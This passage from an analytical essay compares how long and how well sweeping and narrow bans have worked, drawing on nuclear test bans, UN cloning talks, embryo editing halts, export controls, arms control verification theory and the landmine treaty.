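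Even this easy limit caused a long argument over measurement. Analysts had to estimate an explosion's yield from the tremor it caused, but the same explosion produces different tremors in different rock. Weapon designers also wanted to test as close to the limit as possible. The two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of exceeding the limit and wanted stronger verification before ratifying. Many seismologists thought much of the apparent excess came from the hard, old rock at the main Soviet site, which carries seismic waves more efficiently than the ground in Nevada. The treaty took effect in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, although both countries had said they would respect it in the meantime.

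### Explosions for digging canals and putting out fires

A nuclear explosive can also move a great deal of earth. Under Project Plowshare, the United States set off 27 devices to explore such uses and came close to blasting out a harbour in Alaska. The Soviet programme was much larger. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988 for some thirteen purposes. Some put out burning gas wells, and one in 1965 created a lake in Kazakhstan. That explosion seemed to violate the 1963 treaty, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, but nobody pursued the matter.

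These projects made a complete ban on weapon tests difficult, because an engineer digging a canal and a weapon designer could use the same device and learn some of the same things. American and Soviet negotiators considered allowing peaceful explosions if the other side could examine the inside of the device first. Plowshare's supporters objected that neither government would agree to this in practice, so the condition would end the programme. They proposed an annual quota instead, but a quota would have left a permanent gap in the ban.

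A separate treaty in 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to peaceful explosions too. It also allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1.5 megatons, enough for a Soviet plan to redirect rivers, provided that foreign observers could measure them on site. The 1996 treaty ended the problem by prohibiting every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, so monitors now have to establish only that a nuclear explosion took place. This required little sacrifice, since the United States had abandoned Plowshare in the 1970s and the Soviet Union had stopped its own programme by 1989. If either country had been relying on nuclear excavation, such a broad ban would have been much harder to negotiate.

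### The 1996 treaty and the near-halt since 1998

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, when testing had nearly stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China finished their final series in January and July 1996, before they signed. So the treaty mostly confirmed a halt that these governments had already chosen, or were willing to choose once they had the data they wanted.

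The Arms Control Association counts only ten tests since then, all by countries that had not signed. India and Pakistan each tested twice in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by all 44 countries that its drafters listed as having nuclear technology, and nine ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The requirement was meant to make the ban universal, but it allows any one of these nine countries to keep the treaty from taking effect.

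The treaty organisation built its monitoring network anyway, at a running cost of roughly $130 million a year. In February 2026 the network had 307 certified stations of a planned 337, which detect tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the five-kiloton threshold estimated for underground tests in 1958. But the 1996 treaty bans even the smallest self-sustaining nuclear explosion, which is well below what can be detected from a distance, whereas the 1963 and 1974 limits covered only tests that governments could detect remotely. Inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

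### A disputed tremor and the American threat to resume

On October 30, 2025, President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing because other countries were doing it. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025). According to CNN, officials at the agency that looks after American warheads were confused by the announcement and planned to steer the president towards their own approach.

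In February 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020, and of using decoupling to muffle its seismic signal. China called the accusation a pretext for American tests. The monitoring network had recorded two tiny tremors there, twelve seconds apart, but they were far too small for the network to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found that one signal was consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake.

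Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that a cavity in a salt dome made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was, the largest reduction on record. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, a cavity would probably make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne explosion could look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. However, the country conducting the test could not be sure of the reduction in advance, and seismologists may be able to detect explosions of only a few tonnes at a site where they have records of earlier tests.

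Such small explosions have limited but real military value. An American scientific panel judged in 2012 that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. A country that cheated could thus learn something useful from tests below the network's detection limit, but it could not test a full-sized hydrogen bomb without being detected.

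American officials have since attacked the treaty itself. In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That month the five older nuclear powers held private talks, and none has described the results. France, Britain and the United States have proposed discussing better ways to monitor test sites. American researchers were also working on detection, and *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a hidden test.

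Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and has long campaigned for the treaty, argues that these doubts are a reason to bring its inspections into force. He seems right, but a country determined to cheat could refuse or delay an inspection, as American negotiators recognised in the 1970s.

Low demand is the best explanation for the long halt among the major powers. They had carried out more than 2,000 tests, and they can now study their weapons with computers and small experiments. The United States has data from 1,030 tests and China from only 45, so China would gain more if everyone resumed testing. Experts whom Losey (2025) interviewed in *Experts* made this point about America's rivals in general. Detection also discourages testing, since no government could secretly test a large weapon and gain an advantage while the others held back. Legal enforcement has contributed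 little. North Korea badly wanted to prove that its weapons worked, and neither the norm against testing nor UN sanctions stopped it.

### The dispute over cloning at the United Nations

To clone an animal, a scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell and stimulates the egg to develop into an embryo. Reproductive and research cloning both create an embryo this way and differ only in what happens to it next. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would put the embryo into a womb to produce a child with nearly the same genes as the donor. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo for a few days and destroy it to obtain stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue.

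In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. Hardly any government defended the practice, so a quick agreement seemed possible. But a group led by Costa Rica, with American support, wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too. By late 2004 the group's draft had 62 backers, while a Belgian draft limited to reproductive cloning had 22, according to Brahic.

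Supporters of a total ban had objections that would apply even if nobody ever tried to make a cloned baby. They thought it wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it. Costa Rica's foreign minister added that adult stem cells could cure the same diseases. Several delegates also worried that researchers might pay poor women in developing countries for their eggs.

They also argued on practical grounds that a partial ban would not work. San Marino's delegate said in a debate recorded by the United Nations that such a ban would help illegal reproductive cloning laboratories to spread. Portugal's delegate doubted that anyone could enforce the limits once research cloning was legal. If laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, a rogue doctor would only need to obtain one and implant it.

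Supporters of a narrower ban replied that a treaty should contain what everyone agreed on. Belgium's draft would have prohibited reproductive cloning without exception and let each country decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Belgium also pointed out that the countries whose scientists mattered most would not join Costa Rica's proposed total ban. Britain said in the debate summarised by the United Nations (2004) that it would neither negotiate nor sign such a ban. South Korea, Japan and others did not want to give up possible treatments for diabetes, spinal injuries and other conditions.

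France supported the Belgian draft although its own parliament had just prohibited both kinds of cloning. Its delegate thought that a rule that covered too much would not become universal. China, which had opposed any mention of research cloning in the treaty, offered to accept provisions regulating it. Singapore's delegate complained that an "all-or-nothing attitude" had wasted three years on a problem that everyone called urgent.

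Neither draft came to a decisive vote. United Nations records show that in November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the subject for two years. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the deadlock continued. Italy then proposed a nonbinding declaration. The committee approved an amended version in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it on March 8 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations 2005).

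The declaration asks governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments can read this as a total ban if they see research cloning as an offence against dignity, or as a ban only on cloning babies if they don't. Britain's ambassador called the declaration ambiguous, in remarks quoted by Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* describes it as "of little consequence".

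By insisting on the broader ban, its supporters lost a treaty against the practice they most feared. They might answer that a narrower treaty would have implied that research cloning was acceptable, and that no treaty was better. That position is consistent if destroying embryos is the main evil, but less so if the aim was to stop rogue doctors quickly.

### National cloning laws and the missing clones

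National laws already differed during the debate, and they still do.

| Country | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A crime since 2001 | Legal with a licence |
| France | A crime, with up to 30 years in prison | A crime, with a lighter penalty |
| Germany | A crime since the early 1990s | A crime under the same law |
| China | Implanting a cloned embryo has been a crime since 2021 | Allowed under research guidelines |
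| United States | No federal ban, but some states prohibit it | Legal in most states, but without federal money |

No scientist has produced credible evidence of a cloned child in any of these countries. A company linked to a religious sect announced one in 2002 but never offered proof. The absence of clones is especially telling in the United States, where federal law has never made reproductive cloning a crime. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it has authority over such attempts, but nobody has seriously tested that claim.

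Reproductive cloning is inefficient and dangerous. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy infants. A doctor who tried this with women would face many miscarriages and probably some deformed babies, for a result few parents want. Low demand and technical difficulty therefore explain the lack of cloned babies better than the scope of any law does.

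Britain has licensed research cloning without any known attempt to implant the embryos, which counts against San Marino's prediction. But few laboratories have taken up the technique, so the prediction has not been tested much. Interest declined after Japanese researchers showed in 2006 and 2007 how to turn ordinary body cells into something like embryonic stem cells without an egg or an embryo. South Korea's most celebrated results in research cloning also turned out to be fraudulent. Scientists in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but by then most of the field had turned to other methods. The Japanese method gave governments that had banned research cloning a way to pursue many of the same treatments, so their bans held back medical research less than anyone could have known in 2004.

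### Embryo editing and the voluntary halt of 2015

Scientists can now change an embryo's genes. The CRISPR method, which biologists developed in 2012, uses a molecule that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme that cuts it. Doctors use it to treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit those changes. A change made in an embryo can appear in every cell of the resulting child and pass to later generations. The method can also cut in the wrong place, or alter only some of the embryo's cells.

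In early 2015, amid rumours that a Chinese team had edited human embryos, a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore called for strongly discouraging any attempt to produce children from edited embryos. Both men had helped lead the pause on recombinant DNA forty years earlier. In April, researchers in Guangzhou confirmed the rumours. They reported that they had edited embryos that could not have developed into babies, and that the editing had produced many errors.

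That December an international summit chaired by Baltimore declared that clinical use would be "irresponsible" until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the purpose. It supported laboratory research on embryos that would not be implanted. Like Belgium's approach to cloning, the halt covered all attempts to start a pregnancy but allowed research. It had no expiry date and no penalties. In 2017 the American National Academies weakened it somewhat by concluding that clinical trials might be acceptable under strict conditions, for serious diseases without a reasonable alternative.

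Congress gave the halt legal force in the United States through a rider, a condition attached to a spending law. Since December 2015, the rider has barred the FDA from spending money to consider any application for a trial that would start with a genetically altered embryo. The law treats any such application as never received. Because a company cannot lawfully begin a trial without the FDA's permission, the rider in effect bans clinical use. Congress must renew it each year and has repeatedly done so. Private laboratories may still edit embryos for research, as a team in Oregon did in 2017.

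The rider also blocks American trials of a related treatment because the change it makes is heritable. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA, and may pass on a fatal disease. Doctors can combine the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Britain legalised this in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. In Mexico, where American rules did not apply, a doctor from New York transferred an embryo made this way to the mother, and the baby was born in April 2016.

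### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. The medical case was weak because clinics could already prevent infection by washing sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people, and at least one twin still had a working copy of the gene. A third edited child was born the following year.

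He had worked largely in secret, and investigators found that he had used forged ethics documents. Several American scientists knew something of his plans beforehand. Some say they tried to dissuade him, but none raised a public alarm. The summit statements had not given anyone the job of receiving warnings, so people who disapproved had to decide for themselves whether to break a colleague's confidence.

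Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors instead charged He with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. China then amended its criminal code, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo faces up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

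The voluntary halt failed to stop a determined man with money and access to a clinic less than three years after the summit. Scientific disapproval and the prison sentence may have discouraged imitators. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but did not go ahead after his country's health ministry called such work premature.

### Calls for a longer halt, and companies preparing for its end

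In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, asked governments to commit to a halt for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then allow particular uses, but only after public notice and debate. Other scientists disliked the word "moratorium" and preferred to write standards for eventual use. An international commission published such standards in 2020, and a third summit in 2023 repeated that the technique was unacceptable for the time being.

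National law was stricter than the scientists' statements. A 2020 survey of 106 countries by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None of the 106 explicitly permitted it. In many other countries, the law was silent or unclear.

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international halt to heritable genome editing. They argued that it was unsafe, that errors would pass to descendants who could not consent, and that it met no pressing medical need. Their members treat existing patients and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against all gene editing. They therefore have a commercial reason to want a clear line between treating patients and editing embryos, though this doesn't weaken their safety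 argument.

Investors, however, were funding embryo editing. In October 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. Its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had considered the United Arab Emirates as a location. Preventive said it would not start pregnancies until it had shown the method to be safe. Manhattan Genomics, another American start-up, aimed to prevent disease, while Bootstrap Bio had discussed working in Honduras. By the start of 2026, none of the three had announced a pregnancy, and all could do their laboratory research in the United States without violating the rider.

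Demand for embryo editing has been low so far, largely because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead have several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and choose a healthy one. Editing would help the few who cannot produce a healthy embryo, such as some couples in which both partners have the same recessive disease. Choosing among embryos offers much less to parents who want to change many genes at once, for example to lower the risk of heart disease or raise intelligence. If editing became reliable enough for that, far more people would want it, and the rider would not apply to clinics abroad.

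## What the cases show about durability, evasion and cost

The halt on embryo editing has mostly held during a period when few people wanted what it forbids, and the same is true of several older bans. The table compares the restrictions to help show whether their scope also mattered, counting years up to December 2026. It omits the two cloning treaties proposed at the United Nations because neither took effect.

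| Restriction | Scope | Who had to comply | Years | Main evasion | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Narrow: two types of experiment | Biologists, voluntarily | Under 1 | None known | Seven months' delay to some work | Held until graded rules replaced it |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Narrow: containment by risk | NIH grantees | 50 | Unauthorised work abroad | 2 or 3 years' delay at most, by one estimate | NIH relaxed them as evidence came in |
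| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Narrow: three kinds of virus | Federally funded laboratories | 3 | Disputed readings of the rule | 11 projects on hold | Gave way to case-by-case review |
| CoCom, 1949 | Narrow: listed goods | 16 countries by 1987 | 45 | False descriptions of goods | $9.3 billion in 1985 for the stricter US version, by one estimate | Delayed Soviet purchases |
| Encryption key limits, 1992 | Narrow: key length | US exporters | 8 | Published code, foreign products | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more | Slowed the spread of strong encryption |
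| Satellite controls, 1999 | Narrow: licences, but for a whole class of goods | US exporters | 15 | Foreign suppliers | $0.6 billion to $2 billion a year in sales, by industry estimates | Eased, except for China |
| AI chip controls, 2022 | Narrow: performance thresholds | Mainly US exporters | 4 | Redesigned chips, smuggling | Lost sales, stronger Chinese rivals | Chips scarce in China; limits partly eased |
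| Partial test ban, 1963 | Narrow: tests in air, space and water | Member states | 63 | Underground tests | Little | Less fallout, continued testing |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Sweeping: all nuclear tests | Three states, voluntarily | 3 | Preparations to resume | Little | Collapsed |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Sweeping: all nuclear explosions | Signatories, though not yet in force | 30 | Tests by non-signatories | About $130 million a year | Ten tests since |
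| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Sweeping: any weapons purpose | Member states | 51 | Secret Soviet programme | An office of about four people | No confirmed use in war by a government |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Sweeping: any weapons purpose | 193 member states | 29 | False declarations | €82.9 million budget for 2026 | Declared stocks gone; Syria used others |
| Landmine treaty, 1999 | Sweeping: all anti-personnel mines | Member states | 27 | Staying out, or leaving | Destroying stocks, clearing land | Far fewer producers; five recent withdrawals |
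| Embryo editing halt, 2015 | Sweeping: all pregnancies from edited embryos | Scientists, voluntarily | 11 | Secret work | Little so far | Three known births |
| Pathogen research ban, 2026 | Sweeping: seven outcomes | Recipients of federal money | Under 1 | Private funding | About 40 projects on hold since 2025 | Too early to judge |

The sweeping rules do better on duration alone, with a median of 27 years against about 12 for the narrow ones. But the comprehensive test ban has been open for signature for 30 years without entering into force, and counting it as zero lowers the sweeping median to 11. The NIH guidelines raise a similar problem, since they restricted most of their field for only about six of their fifty years.

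The costs in these cases include budgets, lost sales and delayed experiments, so they cannot be added up. The cases suggest, though, that monitoring usually costs little compared with the value of the trade or research that a rule prevents.

Evasion has a clearer pattern. People often got around narrow rules by finding lawful substitutes, such as testing nuclear weapons underground, redesigning a chip or printing encryption code in a book. Sweeping rules left fewer lawful substitutes, so those who wanted the forbidden technology tended to work in secret or stay outside the agreement. Lawful evasion is easy to observe, but secret work may go undiscovered for decades, so the record probably makes sweeping bans look more effective than they were.

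### Comparisons within one field

The complete moratorium on nuclear tests broke down within three years, whereas the partial ban that followed is still in force. This supports the view that narrow rules last longer, although the Cuban missile crisis had given both sides a new reason to agree before the partial ban. The partial ban was also less demanding, since it let them keep testing underground. The comprehensive treaty of 1996 is as broad as the moratorium was and has lasted much longer, but by then the major powers had much less reason to test.

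Attempts to control the bomb itself followed a similar course. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has lasted more than half a century. It lets five countries keep their weapons and everyone else produce nuclear fuel under inspection.

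*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history. One of them argues that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in the American lead, and that the NPT became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. If so, a narrower plan might have failed in 1946 too. The NPT is also not narrow for most of its members, because it bars them from having nuclear weapons at all. Its inspections have gaps. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the inspectors confirmed it afterwards.

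The American pathogen rules are better evidence of how much harmless work a rule stops than of how long it lasts. The broad suspension of 2025 covered more than three times as many projects as the 2014 pause, including many on tuberculosis. This supports the view that broad rules stop more harmless work, though the 2026 ban may let some of those projects resume. The fairly narrow review framework of 2017 ran for more than seven years, while President Trump ordered a replacement for the broad 2024 policy before it took effect. The change of president explains this difference at least as well as the wording of the policies does.

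The biological and chemical weapons treaties both ban a purpose, so we can learn more about inspection than about scope by comparing them. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, and it has the better record of exposing violations, but chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for.

The cloning case allows a comparison only of what governments would accept. The total ban had nearly three times as many backers as Belgium's narrower treaty, so its breadth did not make it unpopular, but it did drive away countries whose laboratories mattered most. Supporters of the total ban also opposed the narrower treaty, so it is unclear whether that treaty would have passed if it had been the only proposal. No confirmed clone has appeared under either kind of national law.

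### A measure of the harm prevented

A rule can last a long time and cover little, or cover everything and collapse. A simple formula combines these considerations:

harm prevented = dangerous projects × coverage × compliance × years in force

Coverage is the share of dangerous projects that a rule forbids, and compliance is the share of forbidden projects that stop. In a hypothetical field with ten dangerous projects, a narrow rule that covers 60 percent of them, achieves 90 percent compliance and lasts 20 years prevents 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 20 = 108 project-years of dangerous work. A sweeping rule that covers all ten, achieves 70 percent compliance and lasts three years prevents 10 × 1.0 × 0.7 × 3 = 21 project-years. Because the sweeping rule stops seven projects while it lasts, it would need to last about 15 years to match the narrow one.

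The narrow rule does better here mainly because it lasts almost seven times as long as the sweeping one. The partial test ban outlasted the moratorium before it by an even larger factor, but the Biological Weapons Convention has already lasted 51 years.

The narrow rule also loses its advantage if projects can easily switch to unlisted alternatives, such as a similar microbe or a slightly slower chip. If 90 percent of the projects it stops continue this way, the narrow rule prevents only about 11 project-years, roughly half as many as the sweeping rule. With these numbers, the two rules prevent the same number of project-years when about 81 percent of the stopped projects switch. If the sweeping rule lasted ten years instead of three, they would be equal when only 35 percent switched.

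Adding up project-years makes sense when harms are separate and roughly equal, like minor laboratory infections. The total is misleading if a single successful project would be catastrophic, because prevention after the catastrophe does no good. Suppose a vaccine will remove the danger in three years, and until then each continuing project has a 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Under the narrow rule, an average of 4.6 projects continue, made up of the four it does not cover and 0.6 that break it. The chance of a catastrophe over the three years is about 51 percent. Under the sweeping rule, three projects continue and the chance is about 37 percent.

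The sweeping rule is now the better choice, but only because it holds until the vaccine arrives. If the danger lasted 20 years, the narrow rule would leave 92 project-years of dangerous work. The sweeping rule would leave 179, most of them after it had collapsed. At this level of risk, neither rule would be likely to prevent the disaster.

The formula also leaves out the harmless work that a rule stops. Suppose the field has 100 harmless projects. A narrow rule that stops five of them for 20 years prevents 100 project-years of harmless work, while a sweeping rule that stops all 100 for three years prevents 300. For each dangerous project-year prevented, the narrow rule stops roughly one harmless project-year and the sweeping rule stops roughly 14.

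### Why states refuse the inspections they need

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals often fail to agree on weapons limits that would save them both money because inspections can reveal too much. Admitting enough inspectors would remove each side's fear that the other will cheat, which is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a country is weak, so states often refuse to admit them. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it learns.

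They set this out in a mathematical model of two states, one of which might arm in secret. Leaving out the expense of arming and the lower value of future gains, the state that might arm will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, and *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the deal ends when the weapons appear or when monitors discover the attempt.

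Suppose λ is 0.1. Monitoring must then catch at least a third of unfinished attempts if *G* is four times *S*, and at least two-thirds if *G* is seven times *S*. A state that could safely allow only inspections that catch up to half of them would accept the first deal but have to refuse the second.

Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a technically advanced country to a hundred nuclear weapons would require less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs matter much more if everyone believes the country has none. A total ban partly offsets this because an inspector who finds one forbidden item has found a breach and doesn't need to count the rest.

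Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors learned. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

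Between the wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level" that it wanted to conceal. Interwar governments did manage to limit battleships, which spies could see under construction. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two countries later agreed to ban all intermediate-range missiles, with more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

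The evidence that this problem occurred in all three settings is persuasive, but the evidence that it was decisive each time is less so. Domestic politics may also matter. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make agreement possible.

### How technology limits the choice of scope

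The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe coded each of their 24 military technologies as high or low in distinguishability, and by how widely armed forces and industry use it. An inspector visiting a factory for a widely used technology is more likely to see unrelated secrets. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 technologies yield 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
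|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, such as warships. Agreements relied on spying or limited inspections |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 5 episodes, such as cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

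The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the bottom right-hand corner. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because it has no working verification, though it could also count against the claim that such agreements don't happen. The talks on banning anti-satellite weapons fit the theory better. They failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Moscow wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

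Both theories explain why the superpowers could not agree to freeze their missiles in 1964 but did limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between military missiles and space launchers. In the early 1960s the two used similar boosters and pads, but by 1970 the missiles stood in underground silos and were easy to recognise. Both changes happened within a few years, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

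Vaynman and Volpe also find that negotiators sometimes choose a narrow rule because they cannot verify compliance with a broad one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war, which an enemy would notice, but not their manufacture, which an enemy might miss. Narrow scope can therefore be a result of poor verification as well as a cause of success. Their study excludes components, manufacturing equipment and cryptography, so it has little bearing on most of the export controls in the table.

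### Demand and substitutes

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They sort the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it. Feasibility includes clear lines, the ability to comply, verification and the number of countries that must take part. They find that military value matters most. They build on two earlier studies, by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that effective weapons are the hardest to restrict. Crootof also finds that a ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and clear about what it permits, while Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on simplicity.

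Military value is hard to measure independently of the outcome. Once governments have given up a weapon, historians may conclude that it was never very useful. Officials' estimates from before the ban would be a better measure, but they are often secret or contradictory.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, classify ways of governing technology by who enforces the rules and whether the rules apply to development, spread or use, and look for precedents for each. For powerful military technologies, they find only one multilateral approach with a strong record. In this approach, which they model on the NPT, a few countries keep the technology, observe norms about using it, and compensate the others for going without.

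They also looked for a case in which the major powers held back from developing a powerful weapon without having a substitute, and found no clear one. This fits many of the cases here. Nixon gave up germ weapons when he had nuclear ones. The partial test ban left underground testing available, and computer models later replaced much of that. Outside the military, a new source of stem cells reduced interest in research cloning. But people can nearly always identify some substitute in hindsight, so the claim would be more useful if it specified how good the substitute had to be. The comparison also rests on the researchers' judgement of each precedent. For example, they describe the Wassenaar Arrangement as generally regarded as very successful, although Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its lists.

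In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas examines technologies that people delayed or abandoned, with or without a rule requiring it. Investors neglected mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never went beyond the design stage. Maas finds that moral concern or treaty commitments were the main cause of restraint in only a few cases. Restraint was easier when a project would take a long time, offered no profitable products along the way and belonged to a single institution. His list includes no comparison group of technologies that people went on to build, so it cannot show how much these conditions raise the odds of restraint.

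### The landmine treaty and the argument for total bans

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or touches them, often decades after a war. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed a treaty on December 3 and 4, 1997, to ban them. Members may not make, stockpile, transfer or use the mines, and they cannot join with reservations.

For many years the Mine Ban Treaty was the best evidence for a simple total ban. More than 160 countries joined, and members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries producing antipersonnel mines fell from over fifty to about a dozen. The United States never joined but hardly used these mines after 1991, which suggests that the stigma also influenced non-members. The treaty also inspired a similar ban on cluster munitions in 2008, according to MAG, a mine clearance charity.

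A total ban has practical advantages too. Once an army has destroyed its stocks and stopped training soldiers to lay mines, it cannot easily start again in a crisis. It also cannot defend a particular minefield by claiming to have marked it properly. Campaigners add that partial measures leave civilians at risk. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes a statement that the harm is avoidable "only if all countries commit to preventing any further use".

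Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to leave the treaty, with Poland leaving on February 20, 2026. A country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports new use, production and acquisition of mines, and at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. That total is an imperfect test of the mine ban treaty because it includes casualties from other explosive remnants of war and from mines laid long ago. At least 58 states and territories are still contaminated, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

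The withdrawals suggest that the treaty held best among countries that saw little need for mines. Its lack of exceptions also made leaving more likely, since a government that wanted to mine even one stretch of border had to leave the treaty. Supporters can answer that about 160 countries remain and that an exception for threatened borders would have covered most of the places where armies want mines.

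A narrower agreement, a 1996 protocol, requires armies to make anti-personnel mines detectable, and either to fence and mark minefields or to use mines that destroy themselves. The five countries that left the total ban are still bound by it, as are the United States, Russia, China and India, which never joined the ban. The protocol therefore covers more of the countries that matter most, but it requires much less of them and has not prevented Russia from mining Ukraine on a huge scale. Campaigners had pressed for a total ban because they thought these rules were too weak to protect civilians.

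### What scope still predicts

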